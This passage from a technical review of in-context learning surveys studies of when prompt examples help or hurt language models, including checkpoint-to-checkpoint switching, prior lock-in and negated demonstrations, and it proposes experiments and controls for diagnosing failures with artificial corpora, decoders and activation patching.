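Context can also change a model's internal representations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed ordinary words at random on a hidden grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before it on the grid. As the sequence grew, the model got better at predicting valid neighbours, and its vectors for the words began to form a similar grid. This looks like strong evidence that examples can override the meanings learned in training.

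A simpler explanation requires only induction heads, which can predict a word's neighbours without any map of the grid. The grid in the vectors could be a by-product of how these heads work. The first half of the induction circuit copies the previous word to each position, so a word's average vector over a long sequence would contain a mixture of its neighbours. Words with many neighbours in common would end up close together.

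On this reading, the experiment shows that the circuit can work on new transitions between familiar words, but not that the model has learned a new structure. Llama's training data is not public, but that matters less than usual because a random arrangement of words is very unlikely to have appeared in it.

### Switching between copying and calculating

A copying circuit can also produce the wrong answer. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, wrote prompts in which two rules fit every example. In one test, the examples were sums whose answers happened to count upwards:

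```
8 - 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 - 189 = 3
68 - 60 = ?
```

A model that calculates would answer 8, and one that continues the count would answer 4. The actual prompts had 32 examples. Wen and colleagues tested many checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo3 (2025), an open model with 7 or 32 billion weights. The larger model gave the calculated answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

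The same happened with flipped labels and with examples that all had the same answer. The smaller model often stayed with the simpler pattern. When it had to count letters after examples with identical answers, its accuracy remained near zero throughout training.

Calling the counted answer a failure is partly a matter of judgement, because the examples do not rule it out. But an ideal Bayesian predictor would not keep switching between answers during training. The documents came in random order, so the distribution of training data was the same before and after each switch, and the best prediction should have been the same too.

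A missing topic or circuit cannot explain the switching either, since the same model had calculated correctly 20 billion tokens earlier in training. A missing cue cannot explain it because the prompts did not change. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity contains competing circuits, and that the data it has seen recently determines which one dominates. This resembles the competition between memorizing and generalizing in small transformers, except that here the dominant circuit changes repeatedly.

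Ordinary training noise is an unlikely cause of the swings. One more training step barely changed the model's behaviour, even at a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

The training data for OLMo3 is public, so the researchers could also test the effect of changing it. They continued training one checkpoint of the larger model on documents from periods when the original run had moved towards copying or towards calculating. Each selection moved the model in the expected direction and kept it there, while with randomly chosen documents it kept switching between the two. This is direct evidence that the data influences which circuit dominates, but it comes from one test, and the researchers have not identified what the selected documents have in common.

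Most of the studies described here tested only the final version of a model. Because of these swings, they might have found different results if training had stopped at a different point. The choice of test also matters, since the correlation across checkpoints between flipped-label scores on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43.

### Examples that do not help, or do harm

If the expected answer depends on frequencies, even a hundred examples may not be enough. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and Mistral-7B (the 2024 version) to generate records like those in three tables of data. They compared the frequency of each value in the original table, P(x), with its frequency in the generated records, Q(x):

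distance = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if no value occurs in both. In the card-payment data, the cardholder's occupation has 494 possible values. With 100 example records in the prompt, the distance for this field was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.90 for Mistral.

A hundred records cannot contain all 494 occupations, but that explains only part of the gap. A generator limited to values in the examples could in principle have reached a distance of about 0.25. The models also did poorly on fields with 12 to 16 values, where the distance was between 0.21 and 0.58, while reproducing the frequencies in 100 random records would have given 0.12 to 0.14 on average.

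Neither model generated any fraudulent payments in any sample of 10,000 records, though 0.58% of the original payments were fraudulent. The examples may partly explain this, because about 56% of random sets of 100 records would contain no fraud, and each run used the same set throughout. However, the prompt did give the frequency of fraud.

Pelusi and colleagues call the pattern "prior lock-in" because they interpret it as reliance on frequencies learned in pretraining. In Bayesian terms, the models' prior expectations about occupations or months would be too strong for 100 records to shift. But the developers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the generated frequencies match those in it.

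Other causes are possible. The prompts included summary statistics for numerical fields but no frequencies for most categories. Both models had received instruction tuning, which can make outputs less varied, and the researchers did not test versions without it. Fine-tuning Qwen on a tenth of each table reduced the average distance for categories by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8. This shows that the model could represent the frequencies, but the fine-tuning used 1,116 to 129,668 records, far more than the prompts contained.

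Some correct examples reduce accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 film-review examples and edited some to reverse their meaning. "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. Every example was still correct, and the prompt still told the model to judge sentiment.

With all 32 examples edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B (2023) and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models were almost unaffected. Replacing the example texts with neutral facts, such as where the sun rises, did little harm, so the problem was not just that the prompt had fewer normal examples.

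Qiu and colleagues suggest that the negated reviews make reversal look like part of the task. A model might infer that the label is the opposite of what the emotional words suggest, a rule that fits the edited examples as well as the correct one does. The model would then fail at selecting among topics, because the prompt favours the wrong one even though the model can perform the right one. If the largest models treat negation as part of ordinary sentiment, they need no separate rule for it, which would explain why they are nearly immune. These explanations are uncertain because the researchers changed only the prompts and did not examine what the models had learned in training.

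The order of the examples mattered here, as it did in GINC. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the four unedited examples were in random positions and 58.1% when they came first, furthest from the question.

The effects were smaller on harder tasks but in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the examples in a difficult logic test and reordered the premises, without changing the solutions. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

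### Examples that overcome expectations

Examples can also correct an answer that training has made too likely. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, may say that a peacock has two legs when the image shows three. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models cannot detect the third leg or detect it and give the usual answer anyway. The examples showed other animals with the correct number of visible legs. Four other tasks involved colours, shapes, directions and positions.

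Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B (2025) by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations, but by only 2.9 points on images that matched them. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, the two gains should have been similar. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the first kind of image and lost 1.6 on the second. Versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, much as Min and colleagues had found for older language models.

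The third explanation fits these results best. The larger models had the visual ability, and the examples cued them to use it, somewhat as brief fine-tuning restored a small transformer's recall of stored facts. A test without examples supports this. Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the image representation that decoded to words like "peacock", and Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less.

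Examples did not reliably improve an ability that was weak to begin with. When models counted 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animals to suggest an answer, examples raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. With animals, examples improved the counting of unusual legs but lowered accuracy on normal animals by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models.

The researchers had no access to the models' training frequencies, so they inferred the expected answers from common knowledge, such as the usual number of legs on a bird, and from the models' own behaviour. This is fairly safe for the number of legs on a peacock, but less safe for how often Qwen2.5 had read about each of 494 occupations.

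Sixteen examples overcame the expectation about peacocks, but 100 could not correct the frequencies of occupations. One difference between the tasks is that the image contains the answer, so the examples only have to direct the model to it. In the table task, the model has to combine evidence about frequencies from all the records and then generate values in the right proportions.

### What instruction tuning changes

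Most people use instruction-tuned models, and the tuning could remove some of the failures because it trains models on tasks laid out like prompts. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better with invented labels, by 9.6 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version. But with all labels flipped, no Flan-PaLM model scored clearly below chance, although PaLM had. The tuning made the models better at learning new labels but also made them rely more on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

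The effect seems to depend on what the tuning rewards. Text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, yet it followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model did. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further on many tasks with examples in the prompt, lost less than one percentage point when Min and colleagues gave it random labels. Training on normal labels may have led it to rely on the texts and label names and ignore how they were paired.

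*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes tuning a model with arbitrary symbols as labels, so that it has to learn their meaning from the examples. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the tuning data contained none. The contrast with MetaICL fits the second explanation well, that a model learns to use the pairing in its examples when training makes the pairing necessary. Here the researchers knew which data made the difference because they had written the tuning set themselves.

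Instruction tuning seems to leave the underlying circuit in place. Gao and Gao found that the heads that retrieve labels in a base model still do so after tuning. If so, tuning mainly changes when the model uses the circuit and how strongly the circuit's output affects the result relative to other influences.

The layout of the prompt can have a similar effect. When Liu gave instruction-tuned models plain prompts with identical labels, accuracy was 52 to 87 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. The gap was only 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the prompt used the chat layout from its tuning. The model's weights were the same with both layouts, so the plain prompt must have lacked a cue that the chat layout supplies. Other model families responded differently to the chat layout.

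Instruction tuning has not removed the other failures. The Llama models that did worse after correct but negated examples were already instruction-tuned, and so were both models that missed the frequencies in tables. Differences from pretraining can also survive later training. Wen and colleagues took two OLMo3 checkpoints, one with high and one with low scores on their tests, and trained both further on mathematics. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the high-scoring checkpoint then got 36.3% and the low-scoring one 29.8%, even though the low-scoring one had been pretrained on 400 billion more tokens.

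## How to test which explanation fits a given failure

In a small artificial language, an experimenter can change the training data and the prompts separately, which is not possible in most work on large language models. The three explanations can be called the missing topic (the corpus had no topic for the model to infer), the missing circuit (training never rewarded using earlier context) and the missing cue (the prompt does not retrieve what the model learned).

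### Two corpora with equal transition frequencies

The 2021 random corpus differed from ordinary GINC in too many ways to be a good control. A better control would be a pair of corpora in which each token transition is as frequent in one as in the other, but only one has topics.

GINC makes this easy. Because Xie and colleagues built each topic from permutations, which also give every property exactly one predecessor, each property takes up a tenth of the text in the long run under every topic. If T₁ to T₅ are the topics' matrices, the share of all steps that go from property i to property j is:

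share of i → j = 1/10 × (T₁[i,j] + T₂[i,j] + … + T₅[i,j]) ÷ 5

A single matrix that averages the five produces the same shares. The experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Generate one lookup table, one entity matrix and five topics, and use them for both corpora.
2. For the corpus with topics, write exactly 200 documents from each topic. Random choice would typically give a topic anywhere from 187 to 213 documents, which would shift the frequencies slightly.
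3. For the corpus without topics, write 1,000 documents with the average matrix. Picking a new topic at random before every step has the same effect.
4. Count the token transitions in both corpora to check that they match.

Sampling the second corpus from a table of token transitions would be simpler, but many tokens occur in several cells of the lookup table, so it would also destroy the entities. The corpora would then differ in two ways.

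The program can also produce intermediate versions by picking a new topic every m steps. The transition frequencies stay the same for every m, but topics last longer as m grows. If the missing-topic explanation is right, in-context learning should improve gradually with m.

Both models should have the same architecture, starting weights, training schedule and number of training tokens, and should be tested on the same prompts from the five topics. Their accuracy without examples may still differ, because averaging the topics makes the text less predictable, so it is fairer to compare the slopes of the curves.

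The missing-topic and missing-circuit explanations both predict a rising curve for the corpus with topics and a flat one for the corpus without them. The missing-circuit explanation predicts this because a document with a fixed topic keeps repeating the transitions common in that topic. Comparing the two corpora can therefore show whether training on the transitions is enough for in-context learning, but not which explanation is right.

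Training five more models, each on one of the topics, would help separate these explanations. Each corpus would contain as much repetition as the five-topic corpus, and together they would have the same transition frequencies, but a model trained on a single topic has no need to infer the topic. These models should learn from examples if repetition alone trains the necessary circuit, but not if variation in topic is also needed.

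If the missing-cue explanation is right, both original models may fail at first, but brief fine-tuning on prompts from three topics should also restore the other two in the model that has already learned them. The model trained on averaged text never learned those two separately, so it should improve only on the three in the fine-tuning data.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes a model whose in-context curve is flat, and gives the expected effect of six changes.

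| Change | Missing topic | Missing circuit | Missing cue | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples in the prompt | Still flat | Still flat | Still flat | No |
| Longer examples | Higher at most, but still flat | Higher at most, but still flat | Improves if the added text contains the cue | Only for the missing cue |
| More training topics | Rises | Rises if the topics make earlier text useful | Little change | Only for the missing cue |
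| Repeated phrases in the corpus | Improves only where copying gives the answer | May also improve on new answers | Little change | Yes, on new answers |
| Task named in the prompt | No change | Little change | Improves, even without examples | Only for the missing cue |
| Fine-tuning on some subjects in prompt format | Improves only on what the fine-tuning taught | Improves on other subjects once the circuit forms | Improves quickly on other subjects | Partly |

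Adding examples is the most common test, but it is the least informative. It can show that a model has failed but not which of the three explanations is correct, because they all predict the same result.

A test of the prediction about repeated phrases should use prompts whose answers appear in none of the examples. An ideal predictor trained on text full of repeats would also learn to copy, so better copying would not distinguish a missing circuit from a missing topic. Even with these prompts, a lack of improvement would be weak evidence against the missing-circuit explanation, because the prompts may need a different circuit from the one used for copying.

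Naming the task in the prompt works as a test only if the model has learned what the name means. With an artificial language, some training documents would therefore have to begin with a token for their topic, and the experimenter would leave that token out of the ordinary prompts.

For the fine-tuning test, the experimenter must keep facts about the test subjects out of the fine-tuning data. The experimenter must also limit the amount of fine-tuning, since enough of it could build a missing circuit. Jang and colleagues restored retrieval with a little training on the form of the request, but they caution that their explanation does not cover every retrieval failure.

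### Comparing the curve with known predictors

A flat curve is easier to interpret next to the curve of an ideal predictor, which takes little computation to produce on GINC. For each topic, the standard forward algorithm processes the prompt token by token, updating the probability of each of the 100 hidden states. This gives the probability of the prompt under that topic and a prediction for the next token. The ideal predictor then averages the five topics' predictions, using Bayes' rule to set the weights.

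Xie and colleagues already did part of this calculation, for the prompt topic alone, to decide which answer counted as correct.

Suppose a network scores 60%, an exact Bayesian predictor 97%, and a predictor that already knows the topic 99%. Having to infer the topic lowers the score by only two points, so the other 37 points of the gap come from the network's failure to learn what the corpus contained. If the Bayesian predictor's curve were also flat, the corpus would be enough to explain the failure. The comparison doesn't work when the training process could never produce the prompt, as with Wibisono and Wang's fixed-position corpus.

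The second useful reference is a predictor that only counts what is in the prompt. It is a poor guide on GINC, where the same token can stand for several hidden states. It works better for Markov chains in which the tokens are the states. Park and colleagues compared their networks with predictors of both kinds. The Bayesian one averages the predictions of the stored chains, using these weights:

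weight of a training chain ∝ its share of the training data × product of its probabilities for the transitions in the prompt

The counting predictor applies the add-one rule to the transitions in the prompt and ignores the training chains. Edelman and colleagues note that the ideal predictor using only single-token frequencies has no simple formula when the chains have a finite number of states, so it has to be approximated.

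Shuffling the prompt shows whether a model uses transitions at all. In "a b a b a b a b a", "b" has followed "a" four times out of four, so the add-one rule for two states gives "b" a probability of (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 5/6. Shuffling every token except the final "a" lowers that probability to 1/2 on average. A predictor that uses only single-token frequencies gives "b" a probability of 4/9 before and after the shuffle.

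Park and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on stored chains. They gave it a sequence from a new chain, worked out a transition table from its predictions, and measured how close that table was to the training chains and to an equally large set of fresh random chains. The table should be equally close to both sets if the model only counts, and closer to the training set if it retrieves stored chains. Consistent with this distinction, they could reconstruct training tables from the network's neurons when it was retrieving chains, but not when it was counting.

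Another test is to change the topic partway through the prompt, as *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does on GINC. A predictor that assumes one topic per document needs about as many examples of the new topic as it saw of the old one before it switches, if the two topics are equally common and their examples equally informative. An induction head that copies the latest match could switch after one example.

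A network can match a reference predictor on familiar prompts without using the same method. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 numbers but restricted the inputs to a 10-dimensional subspace. On similar inputs, its error at first resembled that of ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, but with more examples the error of least squares fell several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. On inputs from the other ten dimensions, the transformer did badly, although least squares still worked.

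### Several training runs and several kinds of new topic

A single training run can be misleading, especially near the threshold where Gibson and colleagues found that identical data led to different solutions. If a network learns in context in 30% of runs, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. The experimenter should plot every run, because an average of successes and failures may not resemble any individual run.

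Xie and colleagues chose their training settings partly because the loss curves varied little between runs. This makes their averages more stable, but it may have excluded settings where only some runs learn.

Tests on new topics should include both topics from the same generator and topics with a different kind of rule. Xie and colleagues suggest an intermediate case, in which the model has seen a subject and a sentence structure separately but never together. Success would show that the model can combine parts of known topics.

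A new topic must also be far enough from the training topics. A two-state chain is defined by two probabilities, so each topic is a point in a square. If 2,048 training chains are spread evenly over that square, a new chain is on average about 0.01 from the nearest one. A model that had memorized the training chains would do well on the new chain without learning anything general. Ten-state chains have 90 free probabilities, so a new one is very unlikely to be close to any training chain.

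### Decoding the topic from activations

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model failed to infer the topic or failed to use it. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Abstractions*, looked for the topic in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the values the network computes as it reads a prompt. Six of their 12 tasks were to find the first word of a certain type in a sentence, such as the first noun, and the other six were to apply a logical operation, such as AND, to two five-digit binary numbers. The inputs looked alike within each set, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

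The researchers took the activations at the token just before the answer and guessed the task by a majority vote among the ten most similar activations from other prompts. These guesses were most accurate in the middle layers and improved with more examples. The model was generally more accurate on tasks that were easier to decode. For some of the hardest tasks, including XOR and finding the first adjective, the activations overlapped with those for a control task with random answers, which suggests the model had not identified the task.

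Han and colleagues then replaced a layer's activations with the average for the correct task, which improved performance by about 14% on the word tasks but only 2% on the binary ones. Replacing them with the average for random answers lowered performance by about 15% on the word tasks and 6% on the binary ones. The small gain on the binary tasks could mean that the model encoded the right operation but calculated badly, or that the average represented the operation poorly.

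Fine-tuning only the first ten layers made the tasks much easier to decode, while fine-tuning only the last ten made little difference. With four examples, the model with fine-tuned early layers outperformed the one with fine-tuned late layers by about 37% on the word tasks and 24% on the binary ones. Naming the task in the prompt also improved both decoding and accuracy, but Han and colleagues warn that the decoder may only have detected the changed wording.

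The decoding score depends on which tasks are compared, since tasks with obviously different inputs would be easy to tell apart. A topic can also be a number rather than a category. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied tasks defined by a hidden number and found that the activations varied along a few directions that reflected it. A decoder for such a topic should predict the number.

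The equal-transition control, a model trained without topics, would be a good baseline for the decoder. If the same decoder recovers the prompt topic equally well from that model, the information probably comes from the tokens in the prompt rather than from anything the model learned about topics.

### A topic that is decodable but unused

Suppose a decoder reliably finds the correct topic and beats that baseline, but the model still answers no better than guessing. This would be evidence against the missing-topic explanation, and against the version of the missing-circuit explanation in which no circuit collects evidence from the examples. The remaining problem would be the link between the topic and the answer, which is closer to the missing-cue explanation.

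In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found such a case in open Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 models. They used the hidden-grid test, in which a model reads a long walk between neighbouring words. The models could usually continue the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come at the start of a reply, although the grid was about equally visible in their activations in both cases.

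A second test added examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down. Accuracy reached only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Activations reflected the grid less well for words in the examples than for words in the walk. The models had apparently encoded the grid, but not in a form they could use later.

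The 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested two Gemini models with listed coordinates, and both got almost everything right.

If a decoder recovers the correct answer but the model gives the wrong one, that does not prove the model lost the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the correct answer is either 0 or 1. A model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and it gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when the correct answer is 1. The model always chooses 0 because that answer scores higher, but the correct answer can always be determined from the score for answer 1.

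One test compared a decoder of the final activations with a decoder of the model's scores, in a task that required recalling which of six items went with a name. On 193 wrong answers from a late checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%. There was no sign that the activations contained more usable information than the scores. The appropriate baseline for such a decoder is one in six, because only six of the 25 possible items appear in the prompt.

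At the end of training, steering the activations towards the decoder's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while steering in a random direction corrected 21. This shows that the decoder's direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. Such tests should also include prompts that the model already answered correctly, because steering can make those answers wrong. At an earlier checkpoint, the same method corrected some errors but lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%.

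### Patching a topic from one prompt into another

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test whether they affect the answer. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used patching on Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals. Each prompt had 12 examples. The researchers made a damaged version of each prompt by breaking the relation between the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers, while keeping the length and format.

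They identified 73 directions in the activations at layer 30 that varied most with the target outputs, out of 4,096 dimensions. They then copied different parts of the activations from the intact prompt into the damaged one:

| Part copied | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73 topic directions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
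| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Intact prompt, for comparison | 66.0% | 100% |

In another test, they copied the topic directions from a prompt about a different relation. The model switched to that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the same number of random directions and 3.3% for directions from an unrelated task, about the same as with no intervention.

These controls rule out the idea that any small change would have worked, but the patch could still have transferred the answer "Paris" rather than the relation "capital of". Both prompts had the same question, and layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer network, so the activations may already have contained the answer. A better test would copy the topic directions from a prompt about another country. If the model then named the right capital for the country in its own prompt, the patch must have transferred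 the relation.

Han and colleagues reduced this problem by inserting an average over 100 prompts, in which no single answer should dominate. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports patches that worked nearly as well across contexts as within the same context, and much better than random directions. The tasks included matching landmarks with countries.

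An experimenter could take a failed prompt and patch in the topic from a prompt that works. If the model then succeeded, that would suggest it had the necessary knowledge and lacked only the inferred topic. If it still failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the patch might have used the wrong layer. Tang and colleagues found that patching had almost no effect before layer 15, even when they copied all the dimensions.

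### Geometry as a warning sign

A prompt may also produce unusual activations because it differs from the training data. Hill and colleagues examined the activations just before the output in their regression transformer. Most of the variation lay along the same two directions for every familiar prompt, but the main directions changed from prompt to prompt when the prompts came from the unfamiliar subspace.

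They used this to build a detector. They took a sample of familiar prompts and estimated a region that should contain 95% of such prompts. It contained 94.45% of other familiar prompts but only 19.39% of unfamiliar ones. For a second transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91.48% and 92.9%, so the first transformer's gap came from its training data, not the prompts.

A closer match to the two directions was associated with lower error (correlation −0.557). This correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in error, and part of it may reflect the difference between the two groups of prompts.

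The researchers also tried the method on Qwen3-4B, asking it to decode words in which every letter had been shifted by the same number of places. The model got 43% right for a shift of 13, which is common in text, and 10% for a shift of 4, which is rarer. Its activations were again less consistent for the rarer shift.

Either an unseen topic or an unfamiliar layout could cause a prompt's unusual geometry. To tell which did, the experimenter could compare four sets of prompts, combining known or new topics with the layout of either the training documents or the test.

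### Common errors in these experiments

Averaging topics gives the wrong transition frequencies if some tokens are more common under one topic than another. Suppose that "a" makes up 80% of the text under one topic, where "b" follows it 10% of the time, and 20% under another, where "b" follows it 80% of the time. The simple average is 45%, but if the topics are equally common, "b" follows "a" only 24% of the time in the whole corpus:

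(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.24

Unequal frequencies cause a second problem, because a model could identify the topic by counting single tokens and never learn to use transitions.

Test prompts can also leak into the training data. In an artificial language, this can happen if the same random numbers generate both. Very short prompts are certain to overlap with the corpus. A GINC prompt with three-token examples and no complete example contains only two tokens, a pair that typically occurs thousands of times in 10 million tokens. Accuracy on such prompts is weak evidence about whether the model learns from examples. The training data also contains part of the prompt layout, since about one token in ten in a GINC document is the backslash that separates examples in a prompt.

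When an answer has several tokens, each position needs its own score, because an average over all of them could hide a complete failure to start the task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. Given a label, the model had to resume the right sequence. It learned to predict the first resumed value from the label well after it had learned to continue the sequence once that value was shown, and the two abilities used separate circuits. Translation tests on checkpoints of the OLMo language model showed a similar gap.

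Finally, a network may fail because it is too small, like Arora and colleagues' shallow transformers, or has not trained for long enough, rather than because of its data. To check this, the experimenter should repeat the failed condition with a deeper network and longer training, and also train the original network directly on prompts. If the original network cannot learn even the prompts, its failure after ordinary training is not evidence about the corpus.
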